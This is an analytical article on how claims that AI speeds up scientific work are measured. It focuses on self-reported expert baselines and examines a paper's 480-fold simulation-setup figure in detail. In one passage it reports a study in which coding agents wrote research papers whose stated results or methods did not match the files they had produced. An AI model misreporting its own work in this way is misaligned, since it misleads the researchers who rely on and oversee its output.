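# Self-reported expert baselines in claims that AI speeds up scientific work

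## What a speedup claim compares

Scientists now give AI systems whole pieces of research, such as a literature review, a data analysis or the code for a simulation. Developers of these systems often report how much time the systems save, usually as a *speedup ratio*, which is the time a task takes without the AI system divided by the time it takes with it. A ratio of 2 means the work took half as long. Published ratios range from a little below 1, where the AI system slowed people down, to several hundred. *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (Yang, 2026) reports a median 480-fold speedup in setting up a simulation, measured against experts' self-reported times.

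Such figures inform decisions. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) pooled published speedups in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* and drew conclusions about research investment and publishing reform. In April 2026, Anthropic considered a staff survey in which the average reported productivity gain was about fourfold when it judged whether its model Claude Mythos Preview was doubling the pace of the company's AI progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimated whether AI research could start to accelerate itself, using data on how long tasks take people.

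### The time without AI

One of the two times in a speedup ratio, the time taken with the AI system, is measured with a log or a watch. The other, the *baseline*, is the time the same result would have taken without the system. It is a counterfactual, because nobody produced the result that way on that occasion. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats time saved as a comparison of two whole workflows, one with the tool and one without, each running from when the worker receives the task to when they hand over the finished product.

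The speedup ratio is t_H / t_A, where t_H is the time a person needs alone and t_A is the time with AI help (the symbols come from *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026)). Some studies report the change in time instead. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, divides the expected time with AI allowed by the expected time with AI disallowed, then subtracts one. A value of −50% on that scale is a speedup ratio of 2, and +100% is a ratio of one half. When the speedup is large, a small difference in the percentage of time saved makes a large difference in the ratio. Cutting the time by 99% gives a ratio of 100, and cutting it by 99.8% gives 500.

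A speedup claim compares the time needed to reach the same result with and without AI, but people may use AI for work they would not otherwise do. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, observes that people with coding agents write a fair amount of code they would never have written by hand, such as code for a diagram of all the dependencies between the tasks in a project. Kwa considers the possibility that agents speed up this kind of work more than twentyfold. Even if that ratio is accurate, it is a poor guide to how much more research gets done if the person would not have made the diagram without an agent, because the agent saved them no time.

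### Where a baseline comes from

The simplest method is to have a qualified person do the task without AI and record how long it takes, which gives a *timed baseline*. METR did this for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), paying people for up to eight hours per task. Many attempts failed for reasons that had little to do with the task's length. Some people lacked the expertise, and others gave up, possibly because they were interrupted or got bored. Researchers can sometimes work out the time from a log instead. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that work on the web, reconstructed people's working time from the edit history of their documents, treating any gap of more than an hour as the end of a session.

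A randomized experiment takes its baseline from a group of tasks done without AI. The researcher randomly assigns each task to allow or forbid AI and compares average times across the two groups, so nobody has to imagine how long a task would have taken under the other condition. METR's developer study used this design. Lijo points out that when each task is done only once, under one condition, the experiment gives averages but not the time saved on any particular task. Randomizing also doesn't ensure that times are measured independently of the workers' own reports. METR's developers came away believing that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, and they also reported their own hours on each issue.

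A *self-reported baseline* is an expert's statement, from memory or judgment, of how long a task takes, made without timing the work. Researchers have decent reasons to use one. Few people can set up a difficult simulation in a given field, and they are busy. The task may take days. Often the expert finished the work long ago and kept no record of the hours, so someone would have to repeat it to time it. Timing people is also expensive, even for easy tasks. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* estimates about three hours per task and calculates that 110 tasks, at $15 an hour with one person per task, would cost $4,950 before fees. It reports no controlled human baseline. A specialist in combustion or seismic imaging costs far more per hour and may need a week or two.

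The easiest way to get a human baseline is to assume one. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite an automated chemistry workflow that ran 688 experiments in eight days. If each experiment takes half a day by hand, the speedup is roughly 40-fold, a figure that depends on the half-day estimate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also uses estimates, sorting the tasks that researchers give to coding agents by how long a human would probably need. The method in *BRIDGE* (2026) predicts human completion time statistically from how well AI models perform on a task, because repeated timing studies cannot keep up with the supply of new tasks. It still needs measured human times to calibrate the prediction.

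Some baselines mix these methods. In one test, Claude Mythos Preview had to rediscover the key insights from an unpublished machine-learning task. There was no direct human baseline for this, so Anthropic reports an estimate of between several days and a week for an experienced research engineer, based on a human baseline for a simplified version of the task.

### One project, three ratios

Even when a baseline is carefully timed, someone has to decide which hours to count. *Setup time* is the time spent formulating a problem, choosing a method, writing and configuring code, and tuning it. *Compute time* is the time the computer then spends running the calculation. *Checking time* is the time a person spends reviewing and repairing the AI system's output. A separate choice, which applies to all three, is whether to count *active time*, the hours a person spends working on the task, or *elapsed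 time*, the clock time from start to finish, including nights, waiting and other work.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. An engineer wants to know how heat spreads through a battery pack. Without AI, she starts at 9 a.m. on a Monday and works on it five hours a day between other duties. By 5 p.m. on Wednesday of the following week, after 40 active hours, she has written the simulation and tested it on a small case. The computer then runs it for 72 hours, and she has her result at 5 p.m. on Saturday.

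With an AI system, she also starts at nine on a Monday. She spends half an hour describing the problem and answering questions while the system writes and configures the code, and the same 72-hour run begins at half past nine. At half past nine on Thursday she starts checking the outputs. She corrects some that the system mislabelled and finishes at one.

| What the ratio counts | Without AI | With AI | Speedup ratio |
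|---|---|---|---|
| Setup time | 40 hours | 0.5 hours | 80 |
| Active time | 40 hours | 4 hours | 10 |
| Elapsed time | 296 hours | 76 hours | 3.9 |

All three ratios are correct. The first leaves out the three and a half hours of checking and the run, which takes three days with or without AI. If an AI system did the setup instantly, the first ratio would be infinite, but the third would rise only from 3.89 to 3.92.

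Comparing calendar time gives a still larger speedup. Her setup took nine days and eight hours, or 224 hours, against half an hour with the AI system, a ratio of 448. That ratio is correct for elapsed time, but as a measure of work saved it is too high by a factor of 5.6, because the 224 hours include nights, a weekend and whatever else she was doing.

Published comparisons can mix calendar time with working time. Hebenstreit and colleagues list a speedup of about 150- to 300-fold for a system called BioResearcher, which finishes a cycle of computational research in 8 hours, compared with a traditional 7 to 14 weeks. This range seems to count calendar time, because it requires weeks of 168 hours. With 40-hour weeks, the speedup would be 35- to 70-fold. The same list gives a similar range, about 75- to 300-fold, for PaperQA2, a system that writes encyclopedia-style articles. It takes 8 minutes,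 compared with the 10 to 40 hours that human editors report, which are presumably hours of work.

When timing stops can matter just as much. Lijo imagines two analysts who receive the same AI draft of a one-page brief, which would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft against company filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, accepts it with both errors and finishes in six. Their speedup ratios are 2.6 and 15. Reported speedups for GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, differ in a similar way. According to Lijo, OpenAI's announcement put frontier models at roughly 100 times the speed of industry experts, while the GDPval paper puts GPT-5 at 1.12 to 1.39 times once an expert reviews the output and redoes what fails.

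### What an expert's answer leaves open

An expert who gives a baseline of "about a week" could mean a week for someone who has run this kind of calculation fifty times, or for someone who knows the field but has never opened the software. According to *BRIDGE*, the people who supplied METR's task times had relevant domain knowledge but no context specific to the task. Using such people is reasonable, but a colleague who had worked on the same code for years would probably have been faster, and the speedup measured against that colleague would be smaller.

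The baseline also depends on which tools the expert is assumed to have. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends that people in a human baseline get the same instructions, response format and external tools as the AI system. For a speedup ratio, it may be more useful to assume whatever the expert would really have used without the AI system, which could well include last year's input files. Quality matters too, since a rough answer might take a day and a publishable one a month. An expert recalling a past project will most likely recall the publishable one. The expert also has to decide whether the work began with reading the problem or writing the first line of code, and whether it ended at the first run or at a result worth trusting.

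Authors often leave these details out. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for AI models that interpret images. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of the 49 stated a time constraint. Those baselines mostly measure accuracy, so the omission matters less there than it would in a speedup ratio, which compares times.

An *elicitation protocol* is a fixed procedure for asking experts for estimates, so that all of them answer the same question in the same way. Yang states that the simulation study had no such protocol for its expert times. Without one, estimates can differ because experts interpret the question differently. Anthropic did not publish the survey question behind its fourfold figure, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* lists four things that "productivity uplift" could mean. One is how much slower last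 week's work would have gone without AI. Another is how much faster everybody would have to work without AI for the company to be equally well off. An employee who had used AI for many low-value extra tasks could honestly answer 4 to the first question and much less to the second.

For a scientific task, researchers following a protocol might ask each expert to estimate the active hours of setup needed to reach a specified result at a specified accuracy with their usual tools, counting from when they receive the problem to when they have a result they would accept. They would ask for low, high and best estimates before the expert learned how long the AI system took. These steps don't correct a faulty memory, but they do keep experts from answering different questions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, calls for reports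 to give the number of people in a human baseline, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them and the test conditions. Where expert judgment replaces the baseline, it calls for a description of how the researchers obtained that judgment.

### Reading a ratio as an order of magnitude

An *order of magnitude* is a factor of ten, so a claim of two orders of magnitude means a roughly hundredfold speedup. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, 1, 10 and 100 are at 0, 1 and 2, so equal distances represent equal factors. The engineer's three ratios are at 1.90, 1.00 and 0.59. Doubling or halving a baseline moves any ratio by 0.30. If "two orders of magnitude" means that 100 is the nearest power of ten, it covers every ratio from about 32 to about 316.

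This scale suits human working times because people's times differ by factors more than by fixed amounts. METR found that its baseline times were roughly log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, so it averaged them with the geometric mean. If one person needs 10 hours and another needs 40, the geometric mean is 20 hours, a factor of two from each, while the ordinary average is 25.

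Two other methods help when nobody has timed the baseline. *Sensitivity analysis* means recomputing a result with other plausible inputs to see how much it changes. If the engineer's 40 hours came from memory and the true figure was 20, the setup ratio drops from 80 to 40 and the active-time ratio from 10 to 5. The *break-even error* is the largest factor by which the baseline can exceed the true time before a conclusion fails. For "setup is at least ten times faster", it is 8, because 80 divided by 8 is 10. For "the engineer spends at least ten times fewer hours", it is 1, so any overstatement of the baseline makes that conclusion false.

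## The 480-fold setup-time claim for AI-built simulations

The 480-fold figure comes from a paper Yang posted on 27 March 2026. The paper describes a system that uses three AI agents to turn a plain-language description of a scientific problem into a working simulation. The Plan Agent, a language model, rewrites the request as a file with six parts: the region to simulate, the equations, the conditions at the region's edges, the starting conditions, the quantities to report and the acceptable error. The Judge Agent checks the file, the Execute Agent computes a solution, and the Judge Agent checks the solution.

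The Judge makes five checks before any code runs. It checks whether the units agree, whether the boundary and starting conditions fit together, and whether the problem is *well-posed*, meaning it has exactly one solution and small changes in the inputs don't make that solution jump. It also checks whether the Plan Agent identified the right type of problem and whether the computer has enough power for the calculation. If a file fails, the system redesigns it, up to three times, or the Judge rejects the problem and gives a reason. After the run, the Judge looks for physically impossible results, such as negative concentrations or mass appearing from nowhere.

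Most of the paper is about *silent failures*, in which the simulation finishes and gives a plausible but wrong answer without warning the user. Yang counted them in 134 test cases: 12 problems used to develop the system, 72 tasks from outside scientists and 50 inputs designed to break it. Without the Judge, 56 cases (42%) failed silently. The five early checks cut that to 8, and the later audit cut it to 2 (1.5%). Both remaining failures involved a point where a tiny change in conditions switches the simulated system from one behaviour to another, as when a loaded column buckles.

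That is a large improvement, though the count slightly overstates it. The 12 development problems helped shape the Judge's checks, so success on them was expected. The supplement's list of the 50 hostile inputs also records three that the audit missed, which would make the final rate 2.2%.

Other work also suggests that silent failure is a serious problem. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) analysed 249 engineering simulations that failed an independent evaluation after AI agents submitted them. In 71 of them, the agent had checked its program against a calculation that contained the same error or untested assumption. Something similar can happen in Yang's system, because the Judge works from a file that a language model wrote. If that file describes the wrong problem, a correct solution to it is useless. Yang estimates that about 5% of the deliberately vague requests still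 end with a wrong file.

The time saving is secondary to the paper's claim about reliability. Yang opens the discussion by calling this the paper's only claim, and the abstract doesn't mention time. But the 480-fold figure appears in two tables that compare the system with established simulation packages, and the section on computing costs presents faster setup as the reason to use the system.

### How the ratio is calculated

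The time with the AI system is the clock time from the plain-language request to the first validated solution. The baseline is the self-reported time for an expert in the field to produce a comparable result with standard tools. Yang states that both exclude compute time.

Fifteen people supplied the expert times. Twelve were the scientists who provided the outside tasks, and the other three were researchers who reran the system on their own computers. Those three were a PhD candidate in computational mechanics, a postdoctoral researcher in imaging and a research scientist in scientific computing. The development problems cover fields as far apart as seismology, quantum chemistry and combustion. If the three researchers supplied most of the times for those problems, many of the expert times came from people working outside their own field.

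The 480 figure is the median over the 12 development problems, and the middle half of the ratios lies between 360 and 660. Yang tested some problems much more thoroughly than others. The test on computed tomography (CT), which reconstructs an image of the body from X-ray measurements, used 200 scans, and the system reached 99% of expert image quality. The seismic imaging test used five models of underground rock, and the system reached 95%. The combustion test used 15 combinations of temperature and pressure, and the system's average error was 6.3%, against 3.8% for the expert. Only the CT test was large enough for firm statistical conclusions, and the paper describes the other two as feasibility demonstrations.

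The supplement gives ratios for six of the other development problems, along with the accuracy the system was aiming for.

| Problem | Target error | Error achieved | Reported setup ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbulent flow over a step | 5% | 3.8% | 916 |
| Lowest energy state of helium | 1 millihartree | 0.4 millihartree | 720 |
| Flow of 5,000 grains | 0.001 | 0.00072 | 560 |
| Wave patterns in a rectangular waveguide | 10⁻⁸ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 480 |
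| Light passing through a single slit | 10⁻⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 432 |
| Best shape for a loaded bracket | 0.001 | 0.00061 | 288 |

The two easiest problems give reason to doubt the expert times. Yang calls the waveguide and the single slit sanity checks, and both have exact solutions to compare against. GPT-4 got both right when it wrote code without the Judge's checks. For the slit, the ratio of expert time to system time is 432, so even if the system had finished in two minutes, the expert would have needed more than 14 hours. It is hard to see why someone who works in optics would take that long over a standard exercise.

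Another difficulty is that the definition uses the time to reach a *comparable* result, but the experts' results were often more accurate than the system's. In combustion, the expert's average error was about 40% lower. An expert who recalled how long that solution took would be giving the time for a harder job, which would make the ratio too high. The effect probably varies by problem and may be small in CT, where the two results were very close.

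### The 72 tasks from outside scientists

The larger test is better evidence because its tasks came from outside the company. Twelve scientists at 12 institutions in nine countries submitted them through an independent coordinator. Yang fixed the rules, including what would count as correct, on 15 December 2025, and the system ran its first task on 8 January 2026. The formal registration was submitted only afterwards.

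| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Correct, with an error bound, and passed the quality audit | 58 |
| Correct, with an error bound, but the audit raised a flag | 6 |
| Judge correctly rejected an ill-posed problem | 3 |
| Judge rejected an ambiguous request that could have been fixed | 2 |
| Ran out of memory | 2 |
| Wrong answer | 1 |
| Total | 72 |

An error bound is a calculated limit on how far the answer can be from the true one. The paper's 89% success rate counts the 64 tasks with either of the first two outcomes. Without the Judge, the system succeeded on 38 tasks, or 53%. The coordinator also sorted the tasks by difficulty, and the system succeeded on all 18 textbook problems, 27 of the 30 standard ones and 19 of the 24 at the research frontier.

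For the 58 fully successful tasks, the median quality was 94% of the expert's and the median setup-time ratio was 390 (11 minutes for the system and three days for the expert). The 390 figure is a better headline than 480 because it covers more tasks and outsiders chose them, whereas the 480 comes from the problems used to build the system. It still leaves out the 14 tasks that didn't fully succeed, on which a user would also have spent time.

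In a smaller blind challenge, five more scientists each posed a problem with no guidance on how to phrase it. They judged four of the answers correct and the fifth, on a chemical reactor, partly correct. The setup ratios ran from 290 to 600, with a median of 450. It isn't clear whose time estimates these ratios use. The methods section lists the 12 benchmark scientists and the three replicators as the sources of expert times, and these five belong to neither group.

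### The paper's own caveats

Yang acknowledges that the expert times were collected without an elicitation protocol and warns readers to take the ratio only as an order of magnitude. Yang also recalculates the ratio with different expert times, getting 240 when they are halved and 960 when they are doubled. But halving them is enough to change the order of magnitude, because on a logarithmic scale the nearest power of ten to 480 is 1,000, while the nearest to 240 is 100.

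Yang also has a conflict of interest, which the paper describes as significant. Yang is the sole author and the sole founder of NextGen PlatformAI C Corp, which develops the system. To reduce the conflict, the study used a coordinator and scientists with no ties to the company, and the scientists judged the results against their own solutions. The three replicators reran the 12 development problems on separate hardware and got results within a few percent of one another. Yang also promises a public archive of the code, the data and complete logs of the language model's output.

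These precautions are useful, but they support the reliability claim more than the time claim. Rerunning the software tests whether it gives the same answers on another machine. It doesn't test whether an expert would have needed three days, and nobody timed an expert doing the setup to check.

A smaller uncertainty is which language model the system used when it took 11 minutes. The methods section names Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the supplement names Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a version from October 2024. This matters because the two could take different amounts of time on the same task. The archived logs should show which one was used.

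### Days of 24 hours

For one of the 12 development problems, the table lists five days for the expert, 12 minutes for the system and a ratio of 600. That ratio is correct only if each of the five days is counted as 24 hours, for a total of 7,200 minutes. All the other ratios are also calculated with 24-hour days, and where the expert's time is given in weeks, with seven-day weeks.

Few people set up simulations around the clock. If a day means eight hours of work, five days are 2,400 minutes and the ratio is 200. The table below recalculates this row and two other comparisons from the paper: the median of the 58 successful outside tasks and a simulation of COVID-19 epidemics in eight US counties. Yang left the COVID-19 simulation out of the main table because the choice of epidemic model limited its accuracy.

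| Comparison | Expert | System | Ratio with 24-hour days | Ratio with 8-hour days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One development problem | 5 days | 12 minutes | 600 | 200 |
| Median of the successful outside tasks | 3 days | 11 minutes | 393 | 131 |
| COVID-19 epidemics | 2.5 days | 15 minutes | 240 | 80 |

Ratios for problems timed in weeks fall further, by a factor of 4.2, because a week shrinks from 168 hours to 40. Recomputing all 12 development problems with eight-hour days and five-day weeks lowers the median from 480 to about 152, a figure that does not appear in the paper. This keeps every expert's answer and changes only how days and weeks convert to hours, yet 152 is well below the 240 that Yang gets by halving the expert times.

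The right ratio depends on whether the experts meant working time or elapsed time. Someone asked how long a simulation takes to set up would most naturally answer in working days, and in that case the published ratios are about three times too high as a measure of work saved. If the experts meant elapsed time, including nights, the comparison would be more consistent, since the system's minutes are also clock time. But three working days, from 9 a.m. Monday to 5 p.m. Wednesday, last 56 hours, not 72, so the ratio for the outside tasks would be about 305.

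A separate problem is that the table's summary row gives medians of 11 minutes and three days next to the ratio of 480, but three 24-hour days divided by 11 minutes is 393. The medians of the table's own rows are 13 minutes and 4.5 days, which give 498. That is close enough to 480, because the median of a set of ratios need not equal the ratio of the medians. The 11 minutes and three days match the results for the outside tasks, so they were probably copied from there by mistake. The error doesn't affect the 480 figure.

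### What the clock covered

Yang says that both times exclude compute time, but the system's time is measured up to the first validated solution. Part of the validation happens after the simulation has run, when the Judge examines the finished result. The measured period must therefore include the run, and it is unclear whether the run time was subtracted.

The 11-minute total may still include computing time. In that case, setup took less than 11 minutes and the setup ratio should be higher. If computing took six of the 11 minutes, for example, setup took five, and the ratio for the outside tasks would rise from 393 to 864 with 24-hour days, or from 131 to 288 with eight-hour days. If the total does include computing time, the calculations were also small by the standards of scientific computing, since they finished within 11 minutes.

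The other possibility is that run time was subtracted. This is easy for a computer system that keeps logs but much harder for an expert working from memory, because building a simulation involves running it many times to find bugs and to check whether a finer grid changes the answer. An expert who remembers that a seismic model took five days would have to work out how much of that time was spent waiting for the computer. If the experts' estimates included that waiting and the system's figure did not, the ratio is too high.

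The statement that compute time is comparable for the system and the experts also lacks support. The supplementary figure on scaling divides the system's time among its three agents and contains no compute times for experts. It also shows that the Execute Agent accounts for most of the system's time once a problem has more than about 10,000 unknowns. For these larger problems, much of the wait for a result is time that the setup ratio isn't supposed to measure.

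A "validated" solution is one that the Judge accepted. A scientist might still want to read it before using it, and the ratio doesn't include the time that would take.

### Checking AI-written code by hand

The paper also contains a much smaller ratio, of about 10 to 20. Yang estimates from the replicators' reports that a person would need two to four hours per problem to make the Judge's checks by hand with similar reliability. Dividing that time by roughly 12 minutes gives the ratio.

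The baseline here seems to be a person who already has AI-written code and only needs to verify it. For many scientists in 2026, this is a more realistic alternative than writing everything from scratch, since they can get the code from a general-purpose AI model without Yang's system. The 480-fold figure includes all the time saved by having AI write the code, while the 10- to 20-fold figure is closer to what the automated checks add. The smaller figure also avoids the problem of long days, because the estimate is already in hours.

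It is still an estimate based on three people's reports. Yang didn't compare the Judge with a human analyst but plans to in a follow-up study. The estimate may also be too low, because it covers checking but not repair. Without the Judge, the system succeeded on only 38 of the 72 outside tasks, so a person checking its code by hand would often find something to fix. The repairs could take much longer than the checks.

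## How setup, compute, checking and failures add up

A setup ratio covers only the first stage of a simulation project. The scientist still has to run the code, decide whether to trust the output and, when the AI system fails, get the answer some other way. Adding the time for those stages to both sides of the comparison gives the speedup for the whole task.

### The whole-task ratio

Without AI, the task takes the person's setup time plus the computing:

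t_H = S_H + nC

Here S_H is the human setup time, n is the number of times the finished code runs, and C is the compute time per run. With the AI system, the time is

t_A = S_A + nC + V + fD

where S_A is the setup time with AI, V is the checking time, f is the share of tasks on which the system fails, and D is the time someone then needs to redo the task. The product fD is the redoing to expect on an average task. The whole-task speedup ratio is t_H / t_A.

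Suppose an expert needs 40 hours to set up a simulation and an AI system needs 12 minutes. The AI system is then 200 times faster at setup. If it never fails, the speedup for the whole task also depends on how long the code runs and how long someone spends checking.

| Total compute time | Ratio with no checking | Ratio with 3 hours of checking | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 34 | 9.8 | 41 |
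| 10 hours | 4.9 | 3.8 | 5 |
| 100 hours | 1.40 | 1.36 | 1.4 |

Yang estimates that checking AI-written code by hand takes two to four hours, and the three-hour figure is the midpoint of that range. The checking time matters most when the run is short.

If AI setup and checking took no time, the task would still take nC, so the ratio cannot exceed (S_H + nC) / nC. This ceiling is a case of Amdahl's law, which Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 for computers that speed up only part of a calculation. If a share p of the original time becomes s times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster, which cannot exceed 1 / (1 − p) however large s is. With ten hours of computing, setup is 80% of the original 50 hours, so the ceiling is 5. Making setup 200 times faster already gives a ratio of 4.90, and making it 480 times faster would give 4.96.

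Long runs also make the whole-task ratio less sensitive to the expert's estimate. If setup really took the expert 20 hours instead of 40, the setup ratio would halve. The whole-task ratio would fall from 34 to 17.5 with one hour of computing, but only from 1.40 to 1.20 with 100 hours. The hours saved would halve in both cases.

### Expert hours and time to a result

For a laboratory with plenty of computers and few experts, the setup ratio is close to the actual speedup. Nobody has to attend to the machine while it runs, so nC drops out of the calculation. A specialist who works 40 hours a week can set up one simulation a week by hand, or 200 with the AI system at 12 minutes each. But checking still takes the specialist's time, and at three hours per simulation, the specialist can complete only 12 or 13 a week. Running 200 ten-hour simulations a week would also keep about 12 machines busy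 day and night, so a laboratory with two machines would soon be limited by its computers rather than its experts.

The setup ratio misleads someone who is waiting for an answer, because elapsed time is what matters to them. The table above slightly understates the AI system's advantage in elapsed time, because it adds working hours to machine hours as though the expert worked around the clock. Forty hours of work takes at least 104 hours, from 9 a.m. on Monday to 5 p.m. on Friday. In elapsed time, and without checking, the ratio is 11 for a ten-hour run and 2.0 for a 100-hour run, both still far below 200.

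A scientific answer may also need many runs, and the number can differ with and without AI. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (Alnasir, 2026) separates the time to finish one fixed calculation from the time to reach a scientific result. A project guided by AI may use extra computing for a model that selects which simulations are worth running, and so finish sooner even though one component is slower. Suppose the guidance in the 40-hour example cut the number of ten-hour runs from ten to four. The ratio would rise from 1.4 to 3.5, and most of the gain would come from the runs avoided. Quick setup can also reduce the speedup if it leads people to run more simulations than they need.

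### The same problem on supercomputers

Supercomputer researchers faced this trade-off long before AI systems wrote code. High-level programming languages made scientific software quicker to write but often slower to run, and the field mostly judged programs by how fast they ran. In the early 2000s DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a programme called High Productivity Computing Systems, and several groups tried to define productivity. *Measuring productivity on high performance computers* (Zelkowitz, Basili and colleagues, 2005) presents a model with one component for performance and another for development time.

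Kennedy, Koelbel and Schreiber (2004), in *Defining and Measuring the Productivity of Programming Languages*, whose work the US Department of Defense sponsored, wrote the time to solve a problem P as

T(P) = I(P) + rE(P)

I(P) is the time to implement the program, E(P) is the average time per run, and r is a weight that reflects how many times the program will run. They compared a new language with a standard one using two ratios. Relative power, ρ, is the old implementation time divided by the new one. Efficiency, ε, is the old running time divided by the new one. If X is the total running time in the new language divided by its implementation time, the overall gain is

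(ρ + εX) / (1 + X)

For an AI system instead of the new language, ρ is the setup ratio. Setting ρ to 200, ε to 1 and X to 50 gives 4.9, which is the table's figure for ten hours of computing.

The ε term accounts for differences in how fast the code runs, which a setup ratio leaves out. Yang assumes that the system's code and the expert's need comparable compute time. If the AI-written code ran half as fast, ε would be 0.5, and the overall gain would disappear at X = (ρ − 1) / (1 − ε), which is 398. In the example, the AI system's code would then run for about 80 hours and the expert's for 40. On any longer job, the expert would finish first despite taking 200 times as long to set it up.

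Experts often spend setup time to save running time. Kennedy and colleagues imagine rewriting a program to split its work among many processors. The parallel version takes five times as long to write but runs 50 times faster, so it is at least 25 times as productive overall whenever running takes longer than writing. Some of the days in an expert's baseline may have gone into such tuning. If so, comparing those days with an AI system's 12 minutes is fair only if the AI's code runs as fast as the expert's.

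Reusing a setup spreads the time it took over more runs. If the code runs unchanged, only the product nC matters, so 100 one-hour runs give the same ratio of 1.4 as a single 100-hour run. If each one-hour run needs a fresh setup, the ratio stays at 34. Much research lies in between, because an expert who has built one simulation can adapt its files for the next. If adapting them takes her an hour and the AI system still needs its usual 12 minutes, each further one-hour run is only 1.7 times faster with AI. A ratio measured on first-time setups will therefore be too high for a group that mostly runs variations on one model.

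The number of runs is usually a guess. Kennedy and colleagues point out that it can rarely be known until a program is retired, and that programmers estimate it, perhaps without noticing, whenever they decide to stop tuning. They also list the opinions of experienced developers as one way to measure ρ, alongside timing people directly and logging their tool use. They thought it unrealistic to expect two independent teams to build the same large program in different languages. A single team could build both versions, but it would already know the problem when it built the second. The same difficulties lead researchers to use self-reported baselines today.

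Their model has no term for checking (V) or redoing (fD). They left out faults because programs in high-level languages had not had more of them than other programs. That was reasonable for compilers, which rarely turn a correct program into a wrong one. But an AI system can misread the problem or write code that runs and gives a wrong answer, so the formula needs both terms.

### How large the shares are in practice

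Few studies report what share of a research project's time each stage takes. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents carry out computer science projects from idea to finished paper, producing 117 papers. Runs averaged 13.0 hours for Claude Code, 6.8 for Codex and 4.1 for Kimi Code, and experiments took 67 to 83% of the elapsed time. If everything else had taken no time, the projects would have finished only 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast. The experiment shares overstate compute time because they include the time the agents spent writing and fixing code.

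Kimi Code was the fastest agent, but in 77% of its papers the reported results or methods did not match the files it had produced, compared with 31% for Claude Code and 5% for Codex. None of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference. A ratio based on the time to produce a paper would still have ranked Kimi Code first.

In laboratory work, the instrument takes the place of the computer. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions at a synchrotron, a machine that produces intense X-rays. One scientist directed a team of AI agents that operated the instrument, analysed the data and chose where on the sample to measure next.

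| Session | Starting and connecting the agents | Calibration | Analysis and choice of measurements | Launch | Total setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 52 min | 13 min | 41 min | 6 min | 113 min |
| Second | 35 min | 44 min | 16 min | 5 min | 100 min |
| Third | 16 min | 22 min | 84 min | 11 min | 133 min |

The time to get the agents working together fell by more than two thirds, but total setup time didn't fall, because the third session used a more demanding analysis. Luthra and colleagues estimate that a basic setup would now take about an hour. They added up the shortest time for each stage, and those times come from different sessions.

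They write that a basic setup at this beamline took roughly six hours before the agents, but they cite no record of this. By that figure, the three setups were 3.2, 3.6 and 2.7 times as fast with the agents. The sessions lasted more than 50 active hours in total, and setup took just under six of them. If each setup had taken six hours by hand, the same measurements would have needed about 62 hours, so the speedup for the whole task is roughly 1.2. The true speedup is probably somewhat higher, because the third setup was not a basic one.

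Even so, the figure of 1.2 leaves out much of what the agents did for the scientist, who asked for 23 changes to the running experiment. The median change took 22 minutes from request to first new measurement, whereas such changes used to take a few hours each. At three hours each, the 23 changes would have taken 69 hours, but the sessions lasted only about 50 hours, so most of the changes would probably not have happened without the agents.

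To measure these shares properly, someone has to separate setup from running on the clock. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, show how to do it in a study of whether published code works. Two doctoral researchers independently tried to run the code behind a set of AI safety benchmarks. They started a timer when they began installing the required software and stopped it when the example script finished without errors. Then they subtracted the script's own running time:

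T_setup = T_clone→finish − T_exec

T_exec is the running time once everything is configured correctly. Failed attempts therefore count as setup, which is sensible because finding out why a run crashed is part of getting it to work. This definition would settle whether Yang's 11 minutes include the run, provided that T_exec is also subtracted from the experts' times.

The total time, including the run, averaged about 120 minutes. An ordinary user would probably take longer, because the study kept the better of the two researchers' results and recorded times only for code that worked. Attempts that still failed at four hours were abandoned.

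### When an expert has to redo the failures

Failures can shrink a large ratio even more than computing does. Suppose that computing and checking take no time, and that an expert redoes every failed task from scratch. If r is the setup ratio, the average task takes S_H/r + fS_H, and the speedup is

1 / (1/r + f)

However large r becomes, this cannot exceed 1/f. If one task in ten fails, the speedup is below 10.

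In Yang's test on 72 tasks from outside scientists, the median setup ratio was 390 for the tasks that fully succeeded. The number of remaining tasks that an expert would have to redo is a matter of judgment.

| Tasks the expert redoes | Number | Speedup over all 72 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong answer, two that ran out of memory, two fixable requests that the system rejected | 5 | 14 |
| The same, plus three ill-posed problems that it correctly rejected | 8 | 9 |
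| The same, plus six correct answers that the quality audit flagged | 14 | 5 |

Five is probably too few, because a scientist whose problem is ill-posed still has no result and must reformulate the problem. Fourteen is probably too many, because the flagged answers were correct and might have needed only a second look. About 9 seems fair under these assumptions.

The speedup with eight failures hardly depends on the experts' unverified estimates. Counting their days as eight hours cuts r from 390 to 131, but lowers the speedup only from 8.8 to 8.4. The expert's time appears in both the work saved and the work redone, so most of any error in it cancels out. Counting the failures more carefully would therefore do more to improve the figure for the whole benchmark than checking whether the experts really needed three days.

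The same calculation gives a speedup of 8.8 with Yang's Judge Agent but only 2.1 without it, because without the agent the system failed on 34 of the 72 tasks. Most of the practical time saving therefore comes from reliability.

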